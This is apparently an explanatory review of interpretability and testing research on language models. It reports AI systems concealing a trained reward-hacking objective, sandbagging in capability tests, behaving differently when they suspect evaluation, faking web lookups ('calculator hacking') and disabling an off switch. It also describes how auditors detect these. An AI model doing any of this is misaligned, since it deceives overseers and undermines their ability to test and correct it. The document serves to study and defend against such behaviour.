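Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which had five members at the time, allowed itself more freedom. One of its projects, led by Christina Lu, started from the question of what "the Assistant", the character a chatbot plays, actually is. The researchers explored for a month or two without a definite goal before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to the character. Only then could they test whether holding a model to that direction would make it harder to jailbreak and less prone to strange flattery without making it less capable. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way.

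Nanda's team admires this work and thinks two advantages excuse the lack of a deadline. Lindsey's group is among the first to study the internals of each new Claude model, so it is likely to find something wherever it looks, and its members are good at judging which leads are worth following. Nanda's team doubts that many other researchers have these advantages. That may be right, but a researcher who kept strictly to the two-week rule would probably have dropped the question about the Assistant.

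### Anthropic's reasons, a year later

By December 2026 Anthropic's team had also moved towards work it expects to help within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include that written reasoning has become less informative and that there are more incidents to investigate. He adds that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Engineers who retrain a model to stop flattering users likewise can't be sure that the change will carry over to other contexts.

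The team still does some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training, and it continues to improve its tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. The original lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text and gives every position equal weight, although some contribute mostly noise. The new version sorts the activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and learns how to weight them. In practice, the weighting mostly discards the bad ones. In preliminary tests, the new version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. This is research on a method, but people monitoring models that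 write down less of their reasoning could use it, because they need another way to see those steps.

The two teams reached similar positions for different reasons. Nanda's team gave up its old aim largely because the aim looked out of reach and its measures of progress meant little. Lindsey argues from what safety work now needs. They also differ on how much people can learn about a model without looking inside it. In 2025 Nanda's team was pleasantly surprised by how far it got by reading chains of thought, while Lindsey, a year later, worries that chains of thought are becoming less informative. Both can be right, because they are describing different times. If chains of thought do become less informative, researchers should still try simple methods first, but they will run out of them sooner.

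Both teams agree with much of the case for studying failures first. Google DeepMind's team lists real examples of deception by deployed models among the best things to study, and is happy to study them without white-box methods. But it picks problems by asking what could go wrong with AGI, while someone who puts failures first would pick them from recorded harms. The many scams and fake videos in the AI Incident Database would mostly not qualify for the team. The team will also study a failure that researchers have deliberately trained into a model, if doing so tests something specific they expect to see later.

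Lindsey's team is closer to incident study because it investigates incidents itself, but it thinks investigations should go further. Waymo's report on the roadworks stopped at the driving system's behaviour, while Lindsey's team would also ask what the model was "thinking". The team wants to catch misbehaviour during training and predict the effects of training too, and that work has to happen before an incident.

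### Discoveries that nobody planned

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to the new approach in the comments on Google DeepMind's post. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. Ngo thinks the most important breakthroughs are nearly always like that, so people who ask how their work will be useful within ten years will tend not to make them. He would also like safety to be based on a scientific understanding of intelligence, because people would then know in advance that a solution would work, whereas he says they would be "getting lucky" with engineering fixes.

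Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, answered that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest improvements. He thinks several current lines of work, including monitoring chains of thought, could be what prevents a catastrophe, though perhaps nobody could be sure of that beforehand. He and Ngo therefore disagree mainly about whether people can risk relying on measures they can't prove sufficient. Another commenter wondered whether Ngo's kind of curiosity had produced dangerous AI in the first place. Ngo replied that the field had set understanding aside when it turned to deep learning, and had pursued measurable scores instead.

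The post grants that Ngo's objection might be right. Its authors disagree among themselves about how much undirected research there should be, but they want some of the field to do it. They argue only that the next researcher should probably be more pragmatic, because too many people already choose basic science for its appeal. That argument depends on how many people do each kind of work, and they admit that they find it hard to tell whether reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

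Cammarata's work gives Ngo's side a recent example. Nanda's team counted superposition, the packing of unrelated concepts into the same neurons, among the obstacles to full understanding. Cammarata spent many months looking at neurons and concluded that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. In InceptionV1, an early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In a version with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% were. If this holds up, one reason for giving up on full understanding was mistaken, and long, patient study exposed the mistake. The pragmatists can still ask what anyone can now do with those neurons that they couldn't do before.

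### When the score replaces the understanding

A method can teach people a lot about how a model works without beating a simpler method at anything. If funders and team leaders see only the scores, they will drop that kind of research. Interpretability researchers would also be at a disadvantage, because they have to do the extra work of handling a model's internals while their rivals just write a better prompt. A method can also score well without teaching anyone how the model works, and the newer tools that turn activations into ordinary sentences may already be an example. An auditor may find the sentences useful but can't tell which part of the activations led to any of them, and the language model that writes them may describe a thought that isn't there.

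Google DeepMind's team partly answers the critics by saying that a proxy task can test understanding directly. Researchers who believe they know why a model did something can predict what will happen when they change it, then test the prediction. The team says that beating other methods isn't very important for this kind of work, and it took that view of the experiment with the two models and the word "Wait". But it also thinks that most safety contributions made on today's models are contributions to method, for which it calls comparison with simpler methods crucial. Most projects would therefore still have to compete with simpler methods, which is what worries the critics.

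Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim a few days after the post appeared. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he says that the field has made plenty of progress towards circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful to the model. He values full understanding partly because it makes it much easier to find out what is going on. A commenter asked what full understanding would mean. If it means that a person could answer any question about a model without help from another system, the commenter thinks it is unattainable, because models absorb more of the world's detail than one person can hold. If the aim is to find and fix bugs, the commenter thinks the plan would look quite different. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a reply to both camps, agrees with the pragmatists that research has to be grounded in models' actual behaviour, but suggests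 that each camp misses something.

The pragmatists don't rule out Gao's approach. They would welcome a complicated method from ambitious reverse-engineering if it did better on an important task, but they would not accept a closer reconstruction of the activations as proof that it did.

### Practising on the wrong models

All of this assumes that methods which work on today's models will also be useful on future ones. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post suggested that prefill attacks might be an exception. In a prefill attack, a tester writes the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. Nanda's team found this remarkably effective at extracting secrets. The commenter suspects that it works because current models don't check for it, and that more capable ones will. Researchers could test this by teaching a model about prefill attacks during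 training, then comparing prefilling with white-box methods on that model. The ranking might be the reverse of the one found on ordinary models.

One of the post's authors replied that such specially built models are fine for testing a narrow prediction, but that exploring them freely may turn up only quirks of how somebody built them. He would much rather study a real model that already has the problem, when there is one. The commenter largely agreed about exploration, but still thought that people who develop methods should work more on specially built models.

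The team replies more broadly that if AGI is wildly different from language models, nearly all experimental safety research loses value, not just its own. It expects dangerous systems to look fairly similar to current ones if they arrive soon. But a footnote in the post describes a problem for which the team has no good proxy. Future models might reason in lists of numbers instead of words, so nobody could read their chains of thought. The team considers it extremely important to be able to detect deception in such models, but it is too unsure what they will look like to study the question productively now. In such cases it usually advises waiting until models have advanced enough, which leaves less time to find an answer before people start relying on those models.

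## Have interpretability tools done better than simpler methods?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team began to insist on comparisons with simpler methods after its own method did worse in one. Researchers can compare a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with two kinds of simpler method. The first is a plain probe, which also reads the model's activations. If the probe does better, that shows which tool is better for studying the model's internals, but not whether studying them is worthwhile. The second kind, such as searching the training data or questioning the model, doesn't require access to the internals, so a better result from either would count against studying them at all.

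### Harmful requests in disguise

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of the DeepMind team described a task on which they had expected SAEs to do well. The task was to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion weights, even when the user had added a jailbreak. A classifier trained on such prompts may rely on incidental details of the jailbreaks it has seen, then miss a new one. The team reasoned that a classifier limited to a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar jailbreaks better, because it would have to rely on concepts such as danger or violence.

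The researchers built a training set of 4,046 examples, taking harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They added four jailbreaks and made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

Given one harmful prompt and one harmless one, the plain probe ranked the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time, even in the hardest test. A classifier that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 features, it was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

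The team then trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's copy of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the score, which has a maximum of 1, by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on the new prompts. The copy had apparently lost information that was useful mainly in unfamiliar cases, where a safety monitor's accuracy matters most.

Smith and colleagues could only guess why. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the SAEs may have failed to learn the right concepts. The team also came to doubt that even a perfect SAE should be expected to do better than the simpler method.

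The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data, a benefit the final scores don't show. When the researchers looked at which features best separated the two datasets, they found one for question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while the harmful set contained only instructions, so a classifier could have done well just by looking for question marks. The researchers corrected this and other differences in formatting, which presumably made the plain probe better too. An earlier post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread had called SAE features particularly well suited to finding such flaws in labelled text. But other researchers found similar flaws without an SAE, by looking at the texts that activated an ordinary probe most strongly.

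The comparison covered only two ways of reading activations, so it can't show whether either does better than a language model that simply reads the prompt. The task also came with thousands of labelled examples, which suits a probe, but nobody has that many labelled examples of a model carefully hiding a plan.

### Gains that disappeared

Smith and colleagues say this result alone would not have changed their plans, but other teams were having similar trouble. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, tested SAE probes on many kinds of dataset, under difficult conditions that should have favoured them. SAE probes sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of other methods did not consistently improve results. According to Smith and colleagues, the SAE probes had an advantage only when many labels were wrong, or perhaps when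 data was scarce.

Kantamneni's team wanted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to outperform other methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team says it was repeatedly misled at first by promising results for SAEs. Each time, the improvement disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong rival method.

Similarly, researchers had earlier success using SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's occupations from their biographies, but deleting the gendered words from the biographies turned out to work well too. This makes the SAE result less impressive, though not false, and suggests that SAEs have a real advantage on fewer tasks than people had thought.

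In one exception, an Anthropic team looking for misuse of biology found a slight advantage for SAEs when it took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread over many words. But Kantamneni's team found that SAEs used this way didn't consistently beat a better kind of probe that also combines evidence from the whole prompt.

The DeepMind team therefore cut back its basic research on SAEs. It argued mainly that if SAEs were a big step forward, people shouldn't have struggled to find convincing tasks where they beat the alternatives. The few clear wins were mostly in niche settings. The team speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though it still saw them as useful for exploring mysterious failures.

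By December 2025 the same doubts extended to the team's larger aim of reverse-engineering models. Anthropic kept working on SAEs, and the June 2026 edition of its *Circuits Updates* describes a new type. But the most interesting results since then have come from tests in which someone has to find out what is wrong with a model without being told, and from tools that don't use SAEs.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

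Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, asked four teams to investigate a version of Claude without telling them what it had been trained to do or how. The researchers had trained it to exploit the faults of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during its training. The model first learned about 52 such faults from invented documents about an Oxford study. The faults included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the 52 faults and to conceal that it was doing so.

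Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find it. Advocates of interpretability can reasonably cite this as a case where studying outward behaviour wasn't enough. But the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so we can't tell from their success how much the weights helped. They used SAEs, attacks on the model's behaviour and analysis of the training data, and an ordinary search of that data by meaning also worked well for the task they had used SAEs for. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also have mattered.

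Internal methods fared worse in an audit of deliberate underperformance. A model might do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities so that its developer thinks it safe to release. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere set two teams against each other. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed in certain conditions, and the other had to work out which ones.

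The second team could not reliably identify the models that were hiding an ability, either from their outputs or from their internals. The first team had taught its models to imitate a weaker model convincingly. A little further training on just one correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the hidden ability. This method changes the weights, so an outsider who can only talk to the model can't use it, but it doesn't require understanding the weights. It also sometimes improved the honest models, so an auditor who treated every improvement as a sign of cheating would have raised false alarms.

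The results of the two audits are compatible. In the first, the auditors had to discover an objective that the model had learned from documents, and those documents were available to them. In the second, they had to tell whether a weak performance was genuine, and training tested that more directly than inspection did. Access to the weights is sometimes valuable because people can retrain the model and see what happens, and neither audit shows that its value comes simply from being able to read the weights.

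### From numbers to English and back

With an SAE, somebody has to work out what each feature means. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that instead writes a description of the model's activations (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Kantamneni, whose earlier results had been discouraging for SAEs, helped develop it. The method starts with two copies of the model that researchers want to study.

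They first record the activations $h$ at one layer of the original model while it processes one word or piece of a word. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives these numbers in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs, $z$. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the paragraphs and tries to produce the original numbers. Training reduces the average error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

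where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by trial and error: it writes several descriptions of the same activations, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to a close match.

Nothing in this procedure rewards a description for being true, or even readable. To give the two copies a sensible start, the researchers first trained them on summaries that another Claude model had written. Without that step, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They report the quality of the match as

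$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\text{variance of } h}$$

which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than giving the average activations every time and 1 if it is always exactly right. The summaries typically got the pair to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a plainer account of the method, says the descriptions became more informative as the match improved.

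The two copies could have developed a private code, in which sentences carried a second meaning that only the reconstructor understood. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. These changes made the match only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Auditing with the new tool

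Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried their method on the model with the Oxford documents. This time the auditor was an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they gave different combinations of tools. Its main task was to find the root cause, which meant showing that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented faults in reward models.

Earlier agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the same invented documents as the model, but failed with one trained without them. The first SAE may therefore have just helped the agents search those documents. So the researchers trained both the new tool and a new SAE on general text only.

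With the new tool, the agent could find the root cause just by talking to the model and reading the descriptions. With earlier tools, it had not reliably done so without the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The SAE revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits, and it didn't reliably help the agent, whatever other tools it was combined with.

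When the agent could also search all the training data, the new tool still raised its success rate. But when it could search only the part that contained the invented documents, searching worked well by itself, and the researchers say the descriptions were no benefit and almost a distraction. Given all the data, the agent tended to look in the wrong place because it expected the fault to come from the later stages of training. A good guess about where to search therefore helped about as much as the new tool. The tool mainly helped the agent connect the odd habits, and did not help it find significantly more of them.

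This is the best result so far for looking inside a model on a task where simpler methods also had a fair chance, but it has some weaknesses. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found the relevant concept there. When they trained the tool on a later layer, its descriptions often mentioned particular habits but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the marking rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the old rules had undervalued it. They checked the new marking against their own judgement of 22 reports, but Anthropic had made the model, the tool and the marking scheme.

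A fault that someone has trained into a model may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method for models given further training on a narrow subject. The researchers ran random text through the model before and after that training and subtracted one set of activations from the other, using only the first few words of the text. When they added the difference to the model's activations, the model produced text resembling the material from that training. The Oxford model had broader training, so its traces may be less obvious. Still, a tool will probably do worse on natural faults than its success on planted ones suggests, and simple subtraction would be a good method to compare against in future audits.

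### What a model doesn't write down

The researchers also compared the descriptions with what Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for itself, to see whether it suspected that it was being tested. On 10 of 16 sets of tests, the descriptions suggested this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned it. The tool also flagged two of 50 ordinary sessions with Anthropic's programming agent, and both were conversations about designing tests.

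The researchers couldn't check the measure against what the model really believed, so they checked whether it moved in the right direction. When they rewrote the tests to be more realistic, signs of suspicion became less common or stayed the same. But the percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test. In one scenario, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the simpler method of reading its answers revealed suspicion more often than the tool did. The researchers had sampled only 50 points from each answer, which ran to thousands of words. There is no reason not to use both methods.

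### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer's descriptions often made false claims about the text, and that more training did not reduce the rate. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular source that the passage didn't mention. The descriptions got the general theme right more often than the details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and use other methods to check anything important.

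Those checks are possible because anyone can compare a description with the passage. A claim about what the model was thinking is much harder to check. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is unlikely to be a true account of the model's computation, but the post doesn't call it false, because nobody can rule out that the model was using something related to dogs. A probe can add little of its own, but the verbalizer is a whole language model and could present its own inferences as the other model's thoughts.

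The tool also takes a lot of computing power. For Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, the tool's main training took a day and a half on 16 advanced chips. The tool then writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each token it explains, so explaining every token in a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. A developer could use it to investigate a suspicious conversation but not to monitor millions of users.

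Simpler methods did well here too. The researchers measured the tool's progress partly by whether its descriptions revealed known facts, such as a user's occupation. They acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably score highly on all of those tests. They also tried using the trained verbalizer as the starting point for a model that answers questions about activations. A model trained only to reproduce the preceding words took less compute to train and was often about as good a starting point.

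### Back to single neurons

Researchers built SAEs because they thought single neurons usually mix unrelated concepts. If neurons don't, they are a simpler alternative to SAEs, since the model already has them and they need no extra training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reports that neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs do, meaning that researchers don't need to track more neurons than SAE features to follow what a model is doing.

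Cammarata went further in October and argued that most neurons have one main job, based partly on evidence from shrinking an image model. The smaller model's neurons covered broader categories, so that one neuron responded to many kinds of car. If networks packed unrelated things together when they ran short of neurons, the smaller model's neurons should have responded to more unrelated things. According to Africa's summary of the essay in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons.

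Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model with 35 billion weights in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe each neuron they studied. Given the description, another model could distinguish passages that would make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so a description that said "ships" might pass this test for a neuron that responds only to the *Titanic*. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing the strong activations could have repaired.

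*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply by a little-known group, questions how far the first result generalises. It applies the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and finds that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed at each step rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more. So even if every neuron makes sense, the objection that large models are too complex to explain briefly still has some force.

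Anthropic published two posts on neurons later that month. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that researchers had paid too much attention to what makes a neuron fire and too little to what it does next. A neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's running state, multiplied by how strongly it fires:

$$h' = h + a(x)\,w$$

This is the same operation as steering, except that the input $x$ determines the strength $a(x)$. One neuron in a Llama model fires both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

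The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), compares neurons with other tools on practical tasks. To detect harmful text, Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple search choose neurons from descriptions of what each one does, without any labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Keyword search is a weak baseline, because someone trying to get round a filter will avoid the obvious words. The comparison with trained classifiers agrees with DeepMind's result that labels, when people have them, are more useful than a neat set of concepts.

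For changing a model's behaviour, the result was closer to a tie, as adding a neuron's fixed list of numbers steered models about as well as methods that require training. But steering can fail, and directions that help people detect a fault don't necessarily help them remove it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models. A backdoor makes a model misbehave when it sees a secret trigger. They built a steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used for probes that detect such models, and it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but someone who suspects a backdoor wouldn't normally know the trigger.

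### Forgotten or hidden?

Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, a process called unlearning. They commonly test whether it worked with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on subjects that stand in for weapons-related knowledge. The model should now get those questions wrong but still be able to answer others.

SAEs also did worse at first when used to remove dangerous knowledge from models. Researchers found features for dangerous biology and forced them to negative values whenever they became active, but a method that retrains the model seemed to work better overall. *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that a revised version of the SAE method preserved safe knowledge better than the earlier approaches, which is a real improvement on the measure people were using.

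But a model that answers wrongly may still have the knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had supposedly unlearned material on cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, through a mechanism that resembled a backdoor, and looking at the neurons helped to show how. A developer about to publish a model's weights would want to know this, since anyone who downloads the model might undo the concealment. A determined tester might also discover it by retraining the model and asking the questions again, as the auditors did with the models that underperformed. Examining the neurons also helps explain what the unlearning did, which the test score can't show.

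### Which tasks repay a look inside

A plain probe is usually the best internal tool for catching a known kind of misuse, and its main advantage over having a language model read everything is that it costs less. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) describes probes that detect when a model is earning a good score by cheating, and that cost little enough to run all the time. SAEs have mostly performed worse on this sort of task, and neurons are worth trying when nobody has labelled examples.

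The internal methods for changing a model's behaviour work about equally well, but the simplest thing to try first is still a clearer instruction, which was enough to stop Gemini from disabling its off switch. For finding out whether a model is deliberately underperforming, the evidence favours retraining it over inspecting its internals.

Interpretability tools have done best when an auditor doesn't know what to look for and can't search the training data that caused the problem. Most outside auditors are in that position because companies seldom share their training data, but most also lack the model weights that these tools need. The tools have also helped when a good test score might hide a fault, as it did with unlearning, and when a model's internal suspicions don't appear in what it writes. These cases are close to the ones that worry Amodei and Hubinger most. It is also hardest to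 tell whether a tool is right in these cases, because researchers know the answer only when they planted the fault themselves.

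## Can tests and past incidents reveal failures that have not happened yet?

Amodei and Hubinger want people to look inside models partly because they doubt that a model's behaviour can reveal a failure before it happens. People who study failures can answer that a long record of tests and live use can also give advance warning. Arithmetic partly determines how much such a record can show.

### What a clean record allows

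Suppose testers run a model $n$ times, each run is independent of the others, and nothing goes wrong. If the model fails with probability $p$ on any one run, the chance of that clean record is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The larger $p$ is, the more surprising the clean record would be. Statisticians usually draw the line at a chance of 5%. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) \approx -3$. Since $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, the highest failure rate that fits the record is

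$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The same rule gave the limit on kinds of accident that Waymo's cars have never had.

After 10,000 clean tests, the rule's upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or zero. But a model that fails once in 10,000 uses would still pass all 10,000 tests about 37% of the time. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, testers would need 300 million clean tests.

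Live use supplies that many runs in three days, which is a good statistical argument for learning from deployed systems. The argument works only for failures that somebody notices. If people notice a fraction $d$ of them, a record with no reported failures gives a limit of

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{d\,n}$$

If a system were used 100 million times in a day and nobody reported a failure, the estimated upper limit on failures would be three a day if people noticed every one, and 300 a day if they noticed one in a hundred. If they never noticed any, as with a deception that always works, the lack of reports would set no limit. Waiting for live use also doesn't help with accidents that nobody can undo.

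The rule also depends on future use resembling past use, but attackers choose their inputs deliberately. A fault triggered by one unusual prompt might never appear in a million ordinary conversations, then appear thousands of times in an afternoon after somebody posts the prompt online.

### When the model can tell it is a test

The weakest assumption in testing before release is that the tests resemble real use. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning it can tell when it is being tested, may behave better in tests than after release. The $3/n$ rule then bounds only its failure rate in tests, and running more tests of the same kind tightens that bound without bounding the failure rate in real use.

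In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, so only the tests it doesn't recognise are informative. If it recognises 99% of 10,000 tests, the testers have 100 useful tests, and their upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 3%.

In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker says Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the first model they saw spontaneously raise the possibility of a test. In perhaps 1 or 2% of cases, it wrote that the scenario could be a test of whether it would abandon its main goal. Claude Opus 4.1 later detected tests 22% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 58% of the time, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, cited Claude Opus 4.6's strong evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment, according to *Igor Ivanov's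 Shortform*.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Most of these figures are based on what models write, which makes them hard to compare. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have suspected tests less often, or it may have written its suspicions down less often. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders pointed to suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 never wrote down, so a lower percentage doesn't necessarily mean fewer suspicions.

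### Turning the suspicion down

If researchers can find the part of a model's activations that represents being in a test, they can try to suppress it and run the test again. Nanda suggested using steering this way in May 2025, and Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. Longterm Wiki reports that steering reduced the share of runs in which the model said it suspected a test from about 80% to between 0% and 40%. Misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

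If testers had run the unsteered model 1,000 times and seen no misbehaviour, the $3/n$ rule would have given an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate. The rates under steering are about three to thirty times that limit.

These results don't predict what the model would do in live use, though. Customers don't get the steered model, and adding a direction to the activations can change more than the belief it is meant to change, so some of the extra misbehaviour might come from those other changes. Adding random directions of the same strength is a useful check, because if they caused as much misbehaviour, the result would be weak evidence about evaluation awareness. Where as many as 40% of runs still mentioned a test, the steering had plainly not removed evaluation awareness.

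Even with those doubts, the experiment is one of the better arguments for access to a model's internals. The researchers changed the model's activations to make an ordinary behavioural test more informative, rather than reading them to find a hidden fault. Someone with only black-box access couldn't have made that change.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to solve the same problem from outside the model. In December 2025 it reported on tests built from real conversations with its models. According to Longterm Wiki, evaluation awareness was "far lower" in these tests than in OpenAI's usual tests before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives a fuller account.

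The researchers take a recent conversation with a model already in use, remove identifying details and cut it off after one of the user's messages. A new model, not yet released, then writes the next reply. Another model grades the reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. After release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way to check their predictions. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

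Since a real person wrote the user's side of the conversation, little in it looks like a test. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each whole transcript was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought someone was testing its alignment, and for what they call metagaming, or reasoning about how people oversee it.

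| Type of run | Judged to be a test | Voiced suspicion of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The first column shows what the model could detect when asked, not what it considered during the task. The copy often relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Still, in the worst case, 10,000 replayed conversations would leave about 9,500 useful runs, while 10,000 traditional tests would leave almost none.

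The forecasts were useful but uneven. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of a release and a type of misbehaviour. OpenAI also has a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times, and testing with the difficult prompts did so 7 times.

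A much simpler method, which assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations gave better forecasts in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed a lot. This is decent evidence for relying on the record of past failures, since for familiar faults in similar models that record was often as good a guide as an elaborate simulation. But the old rate can't be used to predict a fault the old model didn't have.

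GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had looked something up, a habit OpenAI called "calculator hacking". Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught this before release, though they ran it afterwards. One fairly common fault is limited evidence that the audit would catch others. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new misbehaviour would turn up in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT conversations, and they found none that did. The $3/n$ rule gives the same threshold for 100,000 runs without a failure. At 100 million uses a day, that rate would allow up to 3,000 failures a day.

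Their worst forecast was also about calculator hacking. They expected it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later found it in 35.2, about 21 times as many. A difference between the replay software and the real product seems to have caused the error. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Rates also changed while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was updating the models' instructions at the time, which may explain some of the change. Whatever the cause, a record with no failures in March predicts June less reliably than the formula implies.

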